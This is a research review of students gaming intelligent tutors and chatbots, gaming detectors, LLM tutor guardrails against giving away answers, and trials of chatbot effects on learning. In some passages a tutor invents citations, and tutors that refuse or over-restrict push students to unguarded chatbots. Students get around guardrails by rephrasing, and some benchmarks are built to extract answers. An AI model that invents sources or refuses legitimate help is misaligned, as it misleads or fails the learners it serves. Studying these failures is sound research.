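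Sale and Muldner tested bottom-out hints, which show students the answer to a step, with 50 Canadian undergraduates who had taken no university mathematics. The students practiced rearranging equations for 40 minutes with one of two versions of an algebra tutor. One version offered only bottom-out hints, and the other offered only general ones, such as which variable to move and by what operation. The two groups did about equally well on a final test after the researchers adjusted for starting scores. The analysis covered only 47 students, so it could have missed a modest difference, but it suggests that giving bottom-out hints doesn't in itself ruin learning.

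How often students asked for the answer may matter more. In the group with bottom-out hints, each additional hint was associated with a final score about 0.4 points lower out of 40, after adjusting for the starting score. In the group with general hints, the number of hints made almost no difference. Students with bottom-out hints also asked for help sooner, typically about 6 seconds after their last entry, compared with 18 seconds for those with general hints. Sale and Muldner suspect that students who used many bottom-out hints had started copying. The students who asked most may also have been struggling most, as in the classroom studies.

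### When the first reply is the whole answer

A general-purpose chatbot has no hint sequence to click through. To get the equation for the blimp from the Cognitive Tutor without thinking, a student has to ask for help three times, copy out the answer, and do the same for the next step, while her skill meter falls. If she pastes the problem into a chatbot, its first reply can give the answer to every step. This isn't gaming in the strict sense, because she has no safeguard to get around, but she misses the same practice.

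A chatbot's reply is also a complete worked example, often explained more clearly than a tutoring system's hints. Judging by the geometry results, a student who works out why each line follows could learn from it. But students using the geometry tutor still had to type in the answer and then face another step, which gave them some reason to understand the last one. With a chatbot, it is up to the student to find another problem and try it alone.

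If the design of a lesson affects gaming as much as the comparisons between lessons suggest, the old estimate of 10 to 40% of students is probably too low for software that gives full answers on request. A later section covers data on how students actually use chatbots, which are a better guide than this extrapolation. The tutoring studies are more useful for identifying who is likely to game the software, which is students who know little about the topic and find it frustrating. These students can also miss out on a lot of learning by gaming. In the 2004 classes, students who started with almost no knowledge of scatterplots and were never seen gaming raised their scores by 61 percentage points in two lessons.

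## Detecting and discouraging answer-seeking

A classroom observer can watch only one student at a time, so researchers built detectors that search a tutoring system's logs for stretches of activity that look like gaming. The logs record every answer and hint request with its time. The tutor can respond to suspected gaming while the student is still working.

### Building a gaming detector

Detectors are usually built from human labels. Coders read short extracts from the log, called clips, that show what a student entered, whether it was right and how long she paused. They label each clip as gaming or not. A program called a classifier then learns which features predict the gaming label, such as very short response times or repeated errors on one step.

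Automatic detection of gaming works only moderately well. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) reports results for one classifier trained on clips of five actions from the algebra Cognitive Tutor. On new clips, its kappa was 0.218. Kappa measures agreement with the human coders beyond chance, where 0 means none and 1 means perfect agreement. Its AUC was 0.691, so given one clip with gaming and one without, it would correctly pick the gaming clip about 69% of the time.

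Luc Paquette and colleagues got better results by asking an expert to think aloud while judging clips and turning the reasoning into 13 patterns. The patterns use simple time limits, which *Effect of Gamification on Gamers* lists:

| In the log | Label |
|---|---|
| Help request after a pause of 5 seconds or less | Did not think first |
| 3 seconds or less per hint | Searching for the bottom-out hint |
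| 9 seconds or more per hint | Read the hints |
| Answer after a pause of 5 seconds or less | Guess |
| Answer one or two characters different from the last | Similar answer |

In one pattern of gaming, a student clicks quickly through to the last hint, enters a wrong answer much like her previous one, and then gets the step wrong again. None of these actions counts as gaming by itself. The rules for detecting such patterns also worked in ASSISTments, a homework website, whereas more complex classifiers tend to lose accuracy over time.

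The rules flagged 4.6% of 89,960 twenty-second clips from 402 seventh graders using ASSISTments, but 94% of the students were flagged at least once. Classroom observers in 2004 caught far fewer students, but they watched each one for less than three minutes. Most students probably game the system occasionally, and a few do it often. In the ASSISTments group, 9% gamed in at least a tenth of their clips.

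Because gaming takes up so little of students' time, even a good detector raises many false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 clips involve gaming, a detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 40 clips correctly and about 48 incorrectly.

Many of the wrongly flagged students may be struggling. *Simulating Disengaged Students to Evaluate LLM-based Tutors* (Meng and Lin, 2026) used simpler rules, under which a wrong answer in less than two seconds could mark a session as gaming. Two people independently labelled 100 sessions and agreed on 84 (a kappa of 0.78). The rules had flagged 21 of those 84 sessions as gaming, but the people labelled only 9 of the 21 as gaming and another 7 as "wheel-spinning", which means practising a skill repeatedly without mastering it. A detector this inaccurate shouldn't be used to punish students, but it can still be useful if the tutor responds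 in a way that would also help a student who is stuck.

### Less gaming or more learning?

Some interventions reduced gaming without raising learning, and several studies didn't measure both. Most of these results come from the review in *Effect of Gamification on Gamers*:

| Intervention | Gaming | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Scooter, an animated dog that sets extra exercises | Fell | Better among students who got many exercises |
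| Ten-second wait for hints, with advice to use them only when needed | Hint use fell | No overall change |
| Graphs showing students their own behaviour | Fell | Not measured |
| Feedback on how students seek help | Help-seeking improved | No gain |
| Learning game with characters and a story | Fell | Rose |

The best-known tool for discouraging answer-seeking is Scooter, a cartoon puppy that Baker, Corbett and Koedinger describe in *Responding to Problem Behaviors in Cognitive Tutors*. Scooter looks happy while a student works normally. If the detector finds moderate evidence of gaming, Scooter looks upset and shows a warning. If the evidence is strong, it sets extra exercises on the steps the student skipped.

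Two students in a trial of Scooter in middle schools near Pittsburgh both began the lesson on scatterplots by choosing variables that belonged on a bar graph, and observers saw each gaming the tutor 10% of the time. "Pat", who worked without Scooter, gamed 19 times on the steps for choosing variables and still got them wrong on the final test, although Pat learned another difficult skill without gaming on it. "Chris", who worked with Scooter, gamed 32 times on the same steps, received six sets of extra exercises, and chose the right variables on the final test.

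Chris never stopped gaming the tutor. Baker and colleagues conclude that a tutor may not need to eliminate gaming if it gives students another chance to learn what they skipped. The cases of two selected students can't establish this, and the full trial, published in 2006, supports it only partly. *Effect of Gamification on Gamers* credits Scooter with better test scores in general, but the 2006 report claimed better learning only for students who received many extra exercises.

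In 2005, Murray and VanLehn tested a ten-second wait aimed at students who click straight through to the answer. The results hinted at a benefit for students who knew little at the start, but the study was too small to confirm it. Aleven, Roll and colleagues instead tried to teach better habits with software that gave students feedback when they misused a geometry tutor's help. Students used the help more sensibly but learned no more geometry.

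Results from the learning game suggest that gaming the system itself holds students back, because the drop in gaming could statistically account for the game's whole advantage on the final test. The results from the hint delay and the help-seeking lessons fit this explanation less well. A student who stops clicking through hints hasn't necessarily started thinking about the step, which may be why extra practice looks more promising than restrictions alone.

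### Games and delayed hints

The largest trial tested games and delayed help with students who tend to game the system. *Effect of Gamification on Gamers* covers 1,976 seventh graders in the south-eastern United States, whom researchers had randomly assigned within their classes to one of four programs for nine weekly half-hour sessions. One group used ASSISTments with immediate hints and feedback. A second did the same problems but got no help or feedback until the end of each set. The third played DragonBox, in which players free a dragon's box from a puzzle that gradually turns into an equation. The fourth played From Here to There!, in which players rearrange one expression into another.

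The researchers could observe gaming only in the first group, since the others had no immediate hints of that kind to exploit. They used the first group to work out how earlier test scores, attitudes to mathematics and other characteristics predicted gaming. They then estimated how much each of the other students would have gamed with immediate help. The average student has a tendency of 0 on their scale, and a student at 1 has about 2.7 times the average student's odds of gaming at any moment. For delayed help, the estimated effect on the algebra test was:

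effect = −0.10 + 0.10 × tendency to game

Delayed help therefore left the average student 0.10 SD worse off and made no difference to a student whose tendency to game was 1. It may have helped students above 1, but they made up about 5% of the sample, and the analysis gave a 10% probability that the benefit does not grow with the tendency to game.

| Compared with immediate help | Average student (SD) | Student at 1 (SD) |
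|---|---|---|
| Delayed help | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| DragonBox | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| From Here to There! | 0.01 | −0.07 |

DragonBox probably helped students whether or not they tended to game the system, while From Here to There! may have held back those who often did. The latter's goals are more abstract, and earlier research linked abstract material to gaming the system. Turning a program into a game is evidently not enough. Removing immediate help for everyone also seems like a bad idea, because most students do worse without it.

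### How guardrails work

Generative tutors must also decide how much help to give, but a language model can produce the whole solution at any time. The simplest safeguard is a prompt telling it not to. ChatGPT's Study Mode, for example, asks questions and gives hints instead of a full answer, according to *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025).

A prompt can also include information about the student. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) describes an experiment on a school practice platform. Developers gave the tutor an estimate of the student's mastery and asked it only to "tailor your tutoring style". The tutor gave away the final answer 55% less often, even though the instruction didn't mention answers.

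Developers can also store the correct solution for a separate program to use when checking each draft reply. The program looks for the answer, an equation from the working or the decisive calculation. If it finds any of these, it sends the student a prepared hint instead of the draft. A second language model can check for what simple matching misses, such as a solution explained entirely in words.

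*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes a tutor for university programming courses that combines several of these methods. Its eight levels of help resemble a long hint sequence, starting with encouragement and rising through a question about the next step, a description of the approach and a worked example of a different problem to the full solution. Before each reply, ordinary software sets the highest level allowed based on the student's record rather than her messages, so she can't raise it by asking for more help. Students who know less get more help. Another program removes solution code from the draft, and a second model checks risky replies and can send them back for revision.

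Pisan's software decides how much help a student gets, so it can give too little. In the first test run, the checks forced revisions in 43% of replies to simulated students who were genuinely stuck. Some of these students had shown faulty code and needed a more specific hint than the software allowed. Others got replies with invented citations because the prompt instructed the tutor to cite course material even when it had found nothing relevant.

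### How often answers still get through

The measured rate at which tutors give away answers depends partly on what counts as an answer. *EduFair-Bench* (2026) counts replying "20 + 4" to a student working out 2 × 12 as giving the answer away, but does not count confirming something the student has already worked out.

Kadir (2026), in *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, measured the rate with and without checks on the tutor's replies:

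| Test | Judges | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 599 single replies, strictest checks | Three AI models | 30% | 0% |
| 480 conversations designed to extract answers | Three AI models | 9% | 2% |
| 120 conversations rated by people | Three people | 27% | 13% |

The strictest checks, which produced the perfect score in the first row, replaced 581 of the 599 replies with prepared text, although the judges had found an answer in only 181. They therefore discarded at least 400 acceptable replies, and average helpfulness fell from 1.92 to 1.30 on a scale from 1 to 2.

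The human ratings are more worrying than the AI judges' ratings. The AI judges caught only about a tenth of the giveaways that a majority of human raters identified, so the giveaway rates they reported are probably far too low. The human raters often disagreed with one another, so the 13% figure is rough, but it hardly suggests that the problem is solved.

The effect of adding a second model is less clear. In the test of single replies, the simple check alone left 11 giveaways, while the check plus a second model left 14, a difference that could be due to chance. In the longer conversations, the second model blocked more replies than the simple check did, but that test didn't measure the second model's separate contribution.

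Pisan reports a better result after several rounds of fixes. Every reply to the simulated students stayed within the permitted level, up from about 77% at the start, and the checks no longer forced revisions for honest students. But each round used only about two dozen messages, and the developers had tuned the tutor on these same tests. Even on new tests, two dozen replies without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate above 10%. Kadir shows that results after tuning can be misleading, since a revised check caught every giveaway in the 200 cases its author had used to improve it but none in 200 new ones.

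General models without such checks do worse. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on mathematics, physics and chemistry questions designed to elicit poor tutoring. The lowest rates of giving away the answer were 14 to 16% of single replies, and the highest was 38%, for one model in chemistry. Most of these models date from 2024, and a single AI model judged whether replies gave the answer away. In informal tests, *TeachLM* (2025) found that the learning modes of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini also sometimes gave answers away, though all three companies have since released stronger models.

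### Testing a tutor on simulated students

Benchmarks such as *SAFETUTORS* let developers look for tutoring failures before students encounter them. In one of its examples, a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x is 2. A good tutor asks her to check by putting 2 into the equation, while a bad one tells her that x is 5 and shows the working.

A benchmark also has to test whether tutors withhold help they should give, or a tutor could score perfectly by never helping. *FairTutor* (2026) therefore labels questions that should get a direct answer, such as a request for a short fact, and penalises tutors that evade them.

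Headline scores can also mislead. Hazra and colleagues report that "pedagogical" failures rose from 17.7% in single replies to 77.8% in longer conversations. These failures cover excessive trust in the tutor, dependence and emotional attachment, not how often the tutor gives away answers. The longer conversations also used different questions that escalated towards a failure, so the increase can't be attributed to length alone.

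Scripted questions don't change in response to the tutor's replies, so some researchers use a second model to simulate the student. Meng and Lin simulated students who were engaged, gaming, wheel-spinning, off task or a mixture of these. They compared a model trained on real ASSISTments records with GPT-4o, which had only a description of the student to simulate.

The trained model's response times were closer to those of real students, but its simulated student types were hard to tell apart. A classifier identified the intended type only 30% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. It identified the type 76% of the time for GPT-4o's simulated students, but they behaved less like real ones. Developers testing how a tutor treats students who game the system need simulated students that are both recognisable and realistic, which neither model produced.

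Five older models then tutored the simulated students in 1,000 conversations of ten turns each. Their scores varied by only 0.01 to 0.03 between types of student, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tutors may have handled gaming well, but the AI judge may also have missed their mistakes. Its relevance ratings had a correlation of only 0.33 with human ratings, or 0.61 after the researchers rewrote the criterion, and it scored conversations with disengaged students slightly too generously.

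*TutorCaseBench* (2026) tries to make its simulated students more realistic by drawing on behaviour and quotations from published studies of real learners. That should help, and these tests can rule out a tutor that hands over answers. But simulated students cannot learn, so only a trial with real students can show whether withholding answers improves learning.

### The other window

Even a perfect guardrail controls only one chatbot, and a student can ask another the same question. Pisan accepts this and aims to make the guarded tutor the easiest option rather than impossible to bypass. He treats refusing too much as a serious fault because it sends students to a chatbot with no guardrails.

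Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, measured how many students go elsewhere. They randomly assigned 132 students in an American introductory programming course to one of four guarded assistants based on GPT-4o. Two gave brief, direct explanations without complete solutions, and two were Socratic, replying only with guiding questions. One assistant of each kind had access to the problem and the student's code, while the other received only what the student typed.

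Twenty students, or 15%, said they had also used another chatbot. The share was 23% with the Socratic assistant that could see the student's work and 9 to 15% with the others. The 23% represents only 7 students, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Explaining why they had used another chatbot, seventeen students complained of inadequate guidance and four of going in circles. One called the assistant "super rigid".

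The true share in ordinary coursework is probably higher. The figure relies on students admitting it, in a study where they were told to use the assistant and got course credit for finishing. The analysis also left out anyone who never used the assistant, so it would have missed a student who went straight to ChatGPT.

Stricter guidance didn't obviously improve understanding among the students who stayed. Right after the tasks, 48% of students with the Socratic assistant that could see their work gave a full explanation of a bug they had fixed, compared with 67% of those with the direct version. This difference wasn't statistically reliable either.

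Gaming detectors can't tell when a student copies an answer from another window, because they use only the tutor's own log. Wild guessing appears in that log as quick, wrong answers, while copying appears as a pause followed by a correct answer. Under Paquette's rules, a pause of six seconds or more before an answer counts as thinking.

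## How students use general-purpose chatbots for schoolwork

Researchers can estimate how often students use general-purpose chatbots for schoolwork by asking students or by looking for signs in records of their work. The two methods produce quite different estimates.

### What students report

Most students use AI, according to surveys. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites figures of 84% for American high-school students and 88% for British undergraduates. More recent polls put the British figure at 94%, according to Slashdot's *AI Boosted Homework Scores, Then Exam Scores Dropped* (2026). But these figures don't distinguish students who once asked for a synonym from students who used AI for every essay they wrote all year.

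Surveys about cheating give much lower numbers. *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots* (2026) covered 4,354 students at six American high schools, and their reports suggest that chatbots haven't changed patterns of cheating. Igor Chirikov of UC Berkeley and his colleagues surveyed more than 95,000 undergraduates at 20 research universities in spring 2024. At least 9% of those who used AI had cheated with it, and the rate was 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly users. The researchers asked about cheating indirectly to make it easier for students to answer honestly. Chirikov told Kapoor that the numbers are still conservative, because students had to recognise that what they were doing wasn't allowed. He also said that the data already feel "from a past life".

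A question about cheating also misses much of what matters for learning. A student who has a chatbot do her optional practice problems loses the practice even though she breaks no rule.

*Artificial Integrity* compared what 81 American undergraduates said about their chatbot use with what they did. It found signs that a chatbot had done most of the work for 41% to 70% of them, depending on which signs the researchers counted. Sina Rismanchian led that study and a much larger one on mathematics homework, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), which summarises the earlier results for 70 students. A fifth of them had relied heavily on chatbots for every written assignment in a philosophy course, and more than half of those with clear signs of AI use denied it. Some of the denials may be honest, since no method of detecting AI writing is perfect, but surveys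 probably understate overreliance by a wide margin.

### What the chatbot gives them

Chat logs record what help students received, which few could recall accurately. In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed 14,637 chatbot replies to 203 students in an introductory AI course at an American university. The students could use the chatbot for their programming assignments but not in exams. It ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and its only instruction was "You are a helpful assistant."

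| What the reply contained | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| A complete solution to the student's task | 55.2% |
| An explanation the student still had to apply | 40.3% |
| A hint | 0.3% |
| A question or a prompt to try | 2.0% |
| No real help with the task | 2.2% |

The 55.2% figure is probably too low. A language model sorted the replies, and when two of the researchers checked 300 of them, they found 57 complete solutions mislabelled as explanations and only 9 explanations mislabelled as complete solutions. Lee and colleagues also excluded the last reply in each of the 2,214 conversations because they wanted to see what the student did after each reply. If a student got a working program and left, the reply containing that program was therefore not counted.

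Students' most common follow-up to an explanation was a question about a concept (41%), while their most common follow-up to a complete solution was a request to write something else (30%).

The amount of help students got barely predicted their later exam scores. Their earlier marks and the kinds of messages they sent accounted for 12% to 30% of the variation in scores, and adding the average level of help raised this by only one or two percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that complete solutions are harmless, because nearly every student got a great deal of help, hardly any got hints instead, and each comparison included at most 173 students.

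### Guarded tools and exam weeks

*Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 unrestricted-chatbot conversations from the same American course with 400 from four optional teaching chatbots designed to guide students with questions and hints. GPT-5 judged that students mainly wanted answers in 92% of conversations with the unrestricted chatbot and 66.5% of those with the teaching chatbots. It classified 2% and 15.5%, respectively, as mainly exploratory.

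The guardrails may not have caused the difference, because the tools were used in other courses, mostly in biology and medicine. The classification is also unfair to one of them, a quiz tool that gave students past exam questions. It scored lower for learning than the unrestricted chatbot, although students used it as its designers intended.

Students often avoided the guidance. Kobler and colleagues report that they ignored it 49% of the time, rephrased their question to get around it 21% of the time and asked outright for the answer 18% of the time. Avoidance may have been less common than this, because the researchers' formula would turn these rates into a score of about 0.5 out of 1, but the average score was 0.23. Students resisted the strictest tool, which replied only with guiding questions until they showed understanding, twice as much as a more flexible one in the same biochemistry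 course, though they used the strict one later in the semester, when they were probably more tired.

Students used the optional tools mostly when exams were close. One tool had 59.7% of its semester's use in a single exam week, though it was only available for the later part of the semester. The most evenly used tool had 41.1% in its busiest week. Messages were 36% to 96% shorter during assessment periods. Some of this may be sensible revision, but students who use a tool mostly in exam week can't be getting the steady practice that tutoring systems were designed around. Students used the unrestricted chatbot much more evenly, probably because they had assignments due throughout the term.

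Human raters concluded that students mostly put homework questions in their own words, and gave 81% of the conversations they checked the lowest possible rating for dependence on assignments. According to the paper's abstract, however, students copy assignment questions word for word to ask for solutions when a chatbot is part of the course. A program that searches chat logs for pasted assignments would miss students who reword the questions.

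### Word problems and graph problems in ALEKS

Chat logs cover only the chatbot that a university provides. To study how other chatbots have affected homework, Rismanchian and colleagues examined students' work in ALEKS, the mathematics program with a mastery requirement mentioned earlier. ALEKS, which more than four million students use each year, estimates which topics a student has mastered and offers those the student is ready to learn next. Its owner, McGraw Hill, added no AI tutoring, hints or solutions to it after ChatGPT appeared, so any effect of chatbots had to come from outside the program.

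The study relies on word problems being easier to complete with a chatbot than graph problems. A student can paste a word problem about rates or mixtures into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. For a graph problem, the student has to read a plot and move points or lines on the screen, so there is little to paste and no short answer to copy back. If students were using chatbots to do their work, time spent on word problems should have fallen after November 2022 while time spent on graph problems stayed the same.

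Researchers compared the time students spent on word problems and graph problems, using 3.2 million records of students learning a topic from summer 2015 to summer 2025. After ChatGPT's release, college students' time on word problems fell by an estimated 2.8% a quarter relative to graph problems, which compounds to 26.9% over eleven quarters.

| Students | Change in time on word problems, relative to graph problems | Plausible range |
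|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| College | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

The pattern by age fits the explanation, since older students do more of their work alone and have easier access to chatbots. Grade 5 shows no detectable change, but its range of estimates is wide enough to include a drop as large as the one in middle school.

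Before ChatGPT, high-school and college students had been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems, so the drop did not continue an earlier trend. Adjusting for that trend makes the later drops larger, at about 36% for college students and 37% for high-school students. The figures in the table, however, describe the gap at the end of the period, after it had steadily widened. A simpler model that assumes one sudden drop gives 10% for college and 14% for high school, which is closer to an average over the whole period.

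### Supervised and unsupervised tests

Rismanchian and colleagues then checked whether the gap persisted when students were supervised. Homework is unsupervised, so they used a placement test that ALEKS provides to more than 400 American colleges. New students take it to be placed in a suitable mathematics course, some with a proctor at a test centre and others alone at home. The researchers had 12.2 million response times.

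| Word problems relative to graph problems, after eleven quarters | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Time per question | No change (−3.0% to +3.1%) | −11.6% (−16.3% to −6.5%) |
| Odds of a correct answer | −25% (−44% to −2%) | +85% |

The 11.6% gap in time on the placement test disappears under supervision. The paper's abstract makes this gap easy to confuse with the much larger one in homework.

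The odds in the second row are the evidence on learning. Students usually take the placement test, practise in ALEKS and then take the test again. The software normally chooses questions to suit each student, which would distort a comparison over time, so the researchers used only the extra questions, about one in thirty, that it assigns regardless of its estimate of the student's knowledge. This left 6,698 supervised answers to 66 questions from mid-2020 to the end of 2025. By the end of that period, the odds of answering a word problem correctly had fallen by 25% relative to the odds for graph problems.

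This result is much less certain than the one on time because it is based on so few answers. The researchers randomly shuffled the labels "word problem" and "graph problem" 1,000 times to test it. A difference at least this large appeared in 5.6% of the shuffles, or in 2.7% when they shuffled only among questions of similar difficulty.

### What 25% lower odds means

Odds are the number of correct answers for each wrong one. If students get 80% of word problems right, their odds are 4, or four right for each one wrong. Cutting those odds by 25% makes them 3, which lowers the score from 80% to 75%. Given the study's range of uncertainty, the new score could be anywhere from 69% to just under 80%.

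FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*, a reprinted Hechinger Report column, says that scores on these problems fell from about 80% to about 60%, and calls this a reduction of roughly 25% in the odds. But that drop in scores would lower the odds from 4 to 1.5, a reduction of more than 60%, which is well outside the study's range. The 25% figure is probably the relative drop in the scores, not in the odds.

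Another analysis of ALEKS data, *Evidence of Students Resorting to GenAI*, presented at a conference in April 2026, also points to a fairly small loss in how well students remembered topics in later checks. Retention fell by just over 5% on average for the 10% of problem types where students had sped up the most, and changed by less than 0.5% for the rest.

A five-point loss, if real, is still serious because these students had practised in a program that required mastery. Copied answers would have caused ALEKS to overestimate what students knew, as they do in knowledge tracing.

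### Was it really AI?

Rismanchian and colleagues inferred chatbot use from the pattern of times and scores, without observing it directly. Some rival explanations fit that pattern badly. Pandemic learning loss or a general decline in effort should have affected graph problems too. If students had become quicker at word problems, they would have been quicker under supervision as well. A change to ALEKS that made word problems faster should also have reduced times at the test centres. Students could have got answers from friends or homework websites, but these were available long before 2022, and it is hard to see why students would have started using them more just then.

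There is therefore strong evidence that outsourcing made homework faster, but weaker evidence that it also made students learn less. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use predicts both lower scores with supervision and higher scores without it. But two separate causes could produce the same result. Students might use chatbots during unsupervised tests, raising those scores, while getting worse at word problems for some other reason, such as weaker reading. Poor reading would hurt word problems more than graph problems, so comparing the two can't rule it out.

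Another possible explanation is that the mix of students taking each test changed. If colleges responded to ChatGPT by sending different students to test centres, the supervised groups in 2021 and 2025 might not be comparable. The homework times and test scores also come from different sets of students, so nobody has shown that the students who rushed their practice were the ones who later got word problems wrong.

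Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, and the fifth has been an intern there. The company might prefer to blame poor results on chatbots rather than on its own program, but it gains little from evidence that students can inflate its estimates of their mastery. The learning loss is probably real, because students who skip the practice should learn less, but its size is very uncertain.

### Homework in a Chinese county

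Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, link homework and exams for the same students, which the ALEKS study could not do. They followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China for up to 30 months. In a June 2025 survey, each student was asked when they had started using AI. The local education bureau supplied exam scores, homework scores and the times when students opened and submitted each assignment.

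Six months after pupils started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher and the average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64. Their scores in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Among AI users, 81% appear to have outsourced their homework, earning high scores in less time than even the fastest non-users needed. About 80% of pupils used AI, so this would be roughly two thirds of the sample. *The 50 Percent Problem*, a blog post hostile to AI in schools, puts the share who fully outsourced their homework at about half.

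The pupils chose whether to use AI, so this isn't an experiment. A pupil who loses interest in school might start using a chatbot and stop studying at the same time. Strömberg and colleagues reply that users and non-users had almost identical scores until the users started, and that only five pupils' scores ever fell by more than 20% over six months when they weren't using AI.

The size of the effect is a reason for caution. It is 1.4 SD when measured on average scores across subjects, and about half that when measured against the spread of scores within one subject. Even the smaller figure is a harm nearly as large as the benefit VanLehn found for step-based tutoring. Few influences on schoolwork are this strong, though it is also unusual for something to replace most of a pupil's homework.

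AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users did about equally well in exams. This suggests that the harm comes from lost practice rather than from AI itself. But few users spent that long. In an email quoted in *The 50 Percent Problem*, Strömberg says that among pupils who had started using AI more than five months earlier, only four spent over 65 minutes on homework, roughly the average for non-users.

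### Compared with gaming the system

Chatbot outsourcing seems to involve more students than gaming did, and much more of their work. In the 2004 classrooms, observers saw 24% of students gaming, but it took up only 3% of the lesson. Among the 70 philosophy students, a fifth had relied on chatbots for all their written work, and in the Chinese county most AI users appeared to outsource homework habitually. The comparison is rough because the tasks, detection methods and supervision differed, with a teacher present in the 2004 classrooms but not during homework.

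Students gamed tutoring systems mainly on the steps they found hard. Chatbot use depends more on how easily students can give the problem to the chatbot, which is why ALEKS users sped up on word problems but not on graphs. The kinds of students involved may also differ. Gaming was most common among students who knew little, whereas in China pupils with high marks were slightly more likely to take up AI, and their exam results suffered more. In chat logs from an experiment, however, Yi and colleagues found that students with less prior knowledge were more likely to take limited or uncritical approaches, such as copying the answer.

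Gaming a tutor shows up in its log, while a student who copies from a chatbot looks like a fast learner. The copying is detectable only if she works implausibly fast, as in the Chinese data, and she can avoid detection by waiting a few minutes before she submits.

Researchers can still detect copying across thousands of students by comparing problems that are easy to paste into a chatbot with problems that aren't, such as those that require moving points on a graph. This comparison is becoming less useful because AI models can now read graphs, and agents that control a web browser can move the points. Once students routinely outsource graph problems too, the difference in time spent on the two kinds of problem could shrink even as outsourcing grows.

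## Controlled trials of unrestricted chatbots

A randomised trial can separate the effect of a chatbot from existing differences between students who use one and students who don't, which homework records can't fully do. Chance decides which students get the chatbot, and all of them then take the same test without it. These trials have found effects ranging from substantial losses to a moderate gain.

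### GPT-4 in Turkish high schools

The best-known trial is the field experiment in Türkiye that the OECD cites. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, randomly assigned nearly 1,000 high-school students to practise mathematics with one of two versions of GPT-4 or with no AI. "GPT Base" looked and worked much like ChatGPT, while "GPT Tutor" had instructions meant to protect learning. The students then took an exam without AI in the same 90-minute session.

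| Compared with no AI | Practice problems | Exam | Exam, in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower | −0.19 |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About level | −0.01 |

The last column comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), which converts the results of 14 trials to standard deviations. The 17% drop and the 0.19 SD drop are the same result, though the percentage sounds worse. Students without AI scored about 31 out of 100 on the exam and students with GPT Base about 26, by a rough calculation from the published figures.

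GPT Tutor withheld direct answers and gave hints designed by teachers. The hints probably explain why it helped more with practice than GPT Base, even though GPT Base would give students the solution. Because GPT Tutor combined both safeguards, the trial can't show which one protected exam scores. This protection required some of the same advance work by teachers as older tutoring systems.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that students tried to use GPT Base as a "crutch". This was easy because, as Strömberg and colleagues point out, the software already contained the homework questions, so students didn't have to copy anything in or think about how to phrase a request.

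### A gain for undergraduates writing essays

Contractor and Reyes found the opposite in a spring 2025 trial with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words on the topic. Half could use any AI tool and had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, open on their screens. The others could use Google, Wikipedia and the college library but no AI. All the students had the same introductory text and took a five-question test afterwards without help.

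They came back about a week later for a ten-question test and a second essay, again without help. Nobody had told them to expect more tests, and none reported studying the topic in between.

Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) higher on the first test and 3.9 points (0.21 SD) higher a week later. The later gain falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068). These averages include the roughly 30% of students who had access to ChatGPT but didn't use it. The estimated gains for those who used it are larger, at 0.41 and 0.30 SD.

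The gains were small, with AI access raising scores by about 0.4 of a question on each test. Some of the first gain may come from cheating, since students with AI access were 9.6 percentage points more likely to admit using unauthorised help on that test. Excluding the students who admitted this reduces the gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody reported or observed cheating on the second test, a week later, so cheating is less likely to explain that gain, though the estimate is less certain.

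The AI group also did better on the second essays, by 0.24 SD (p = 0.083). Together, the two results make a lasting benefit more believable than either would alone.

Both groups worked for about 33 minutes. The AI group spent slightly more of that time reading and searching and slightly less writing, but the extra reading came to only about a minute and a half. If the gain is real, it probably came mostly from better explanations.

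Students who had worked without AI overestimated how much it would have helped. They thought it would have raised their scores on the later test by 25.5 percentage points, while the measured effect was 3.9 points. Students who had been allowed to use it estimated 3.0 points. Access to AI did not reliably change how much students thought they knew about their topic.

### Explaining and writing

A research assistant read the ChatGPT conversations and sorted the students who had used it. Contractor and Reyes call it "augmentation" when ChatGPT worked with the student, for instance by explaining a concept, and "automation" when it did the work instead. These are the groups' scores compared with students who had no AI, in SD:

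| Use of ChatGPT | Students | First test | Test a week later | First essay | Essay a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 46 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Both | 20 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Automation | 7 | 0.29 | −0.24 | 1.50 | −0.14 |

Students who had ChatGPT write for them handed in much better essays but showed no advantage on a test a week later. One would expect this if they had learned less by not doing the writing themselves, but there were only seven of them, so their true result on the later test could plausibly be anywhere from 1 SD behind the comparison group to 0.5 SD ahead.

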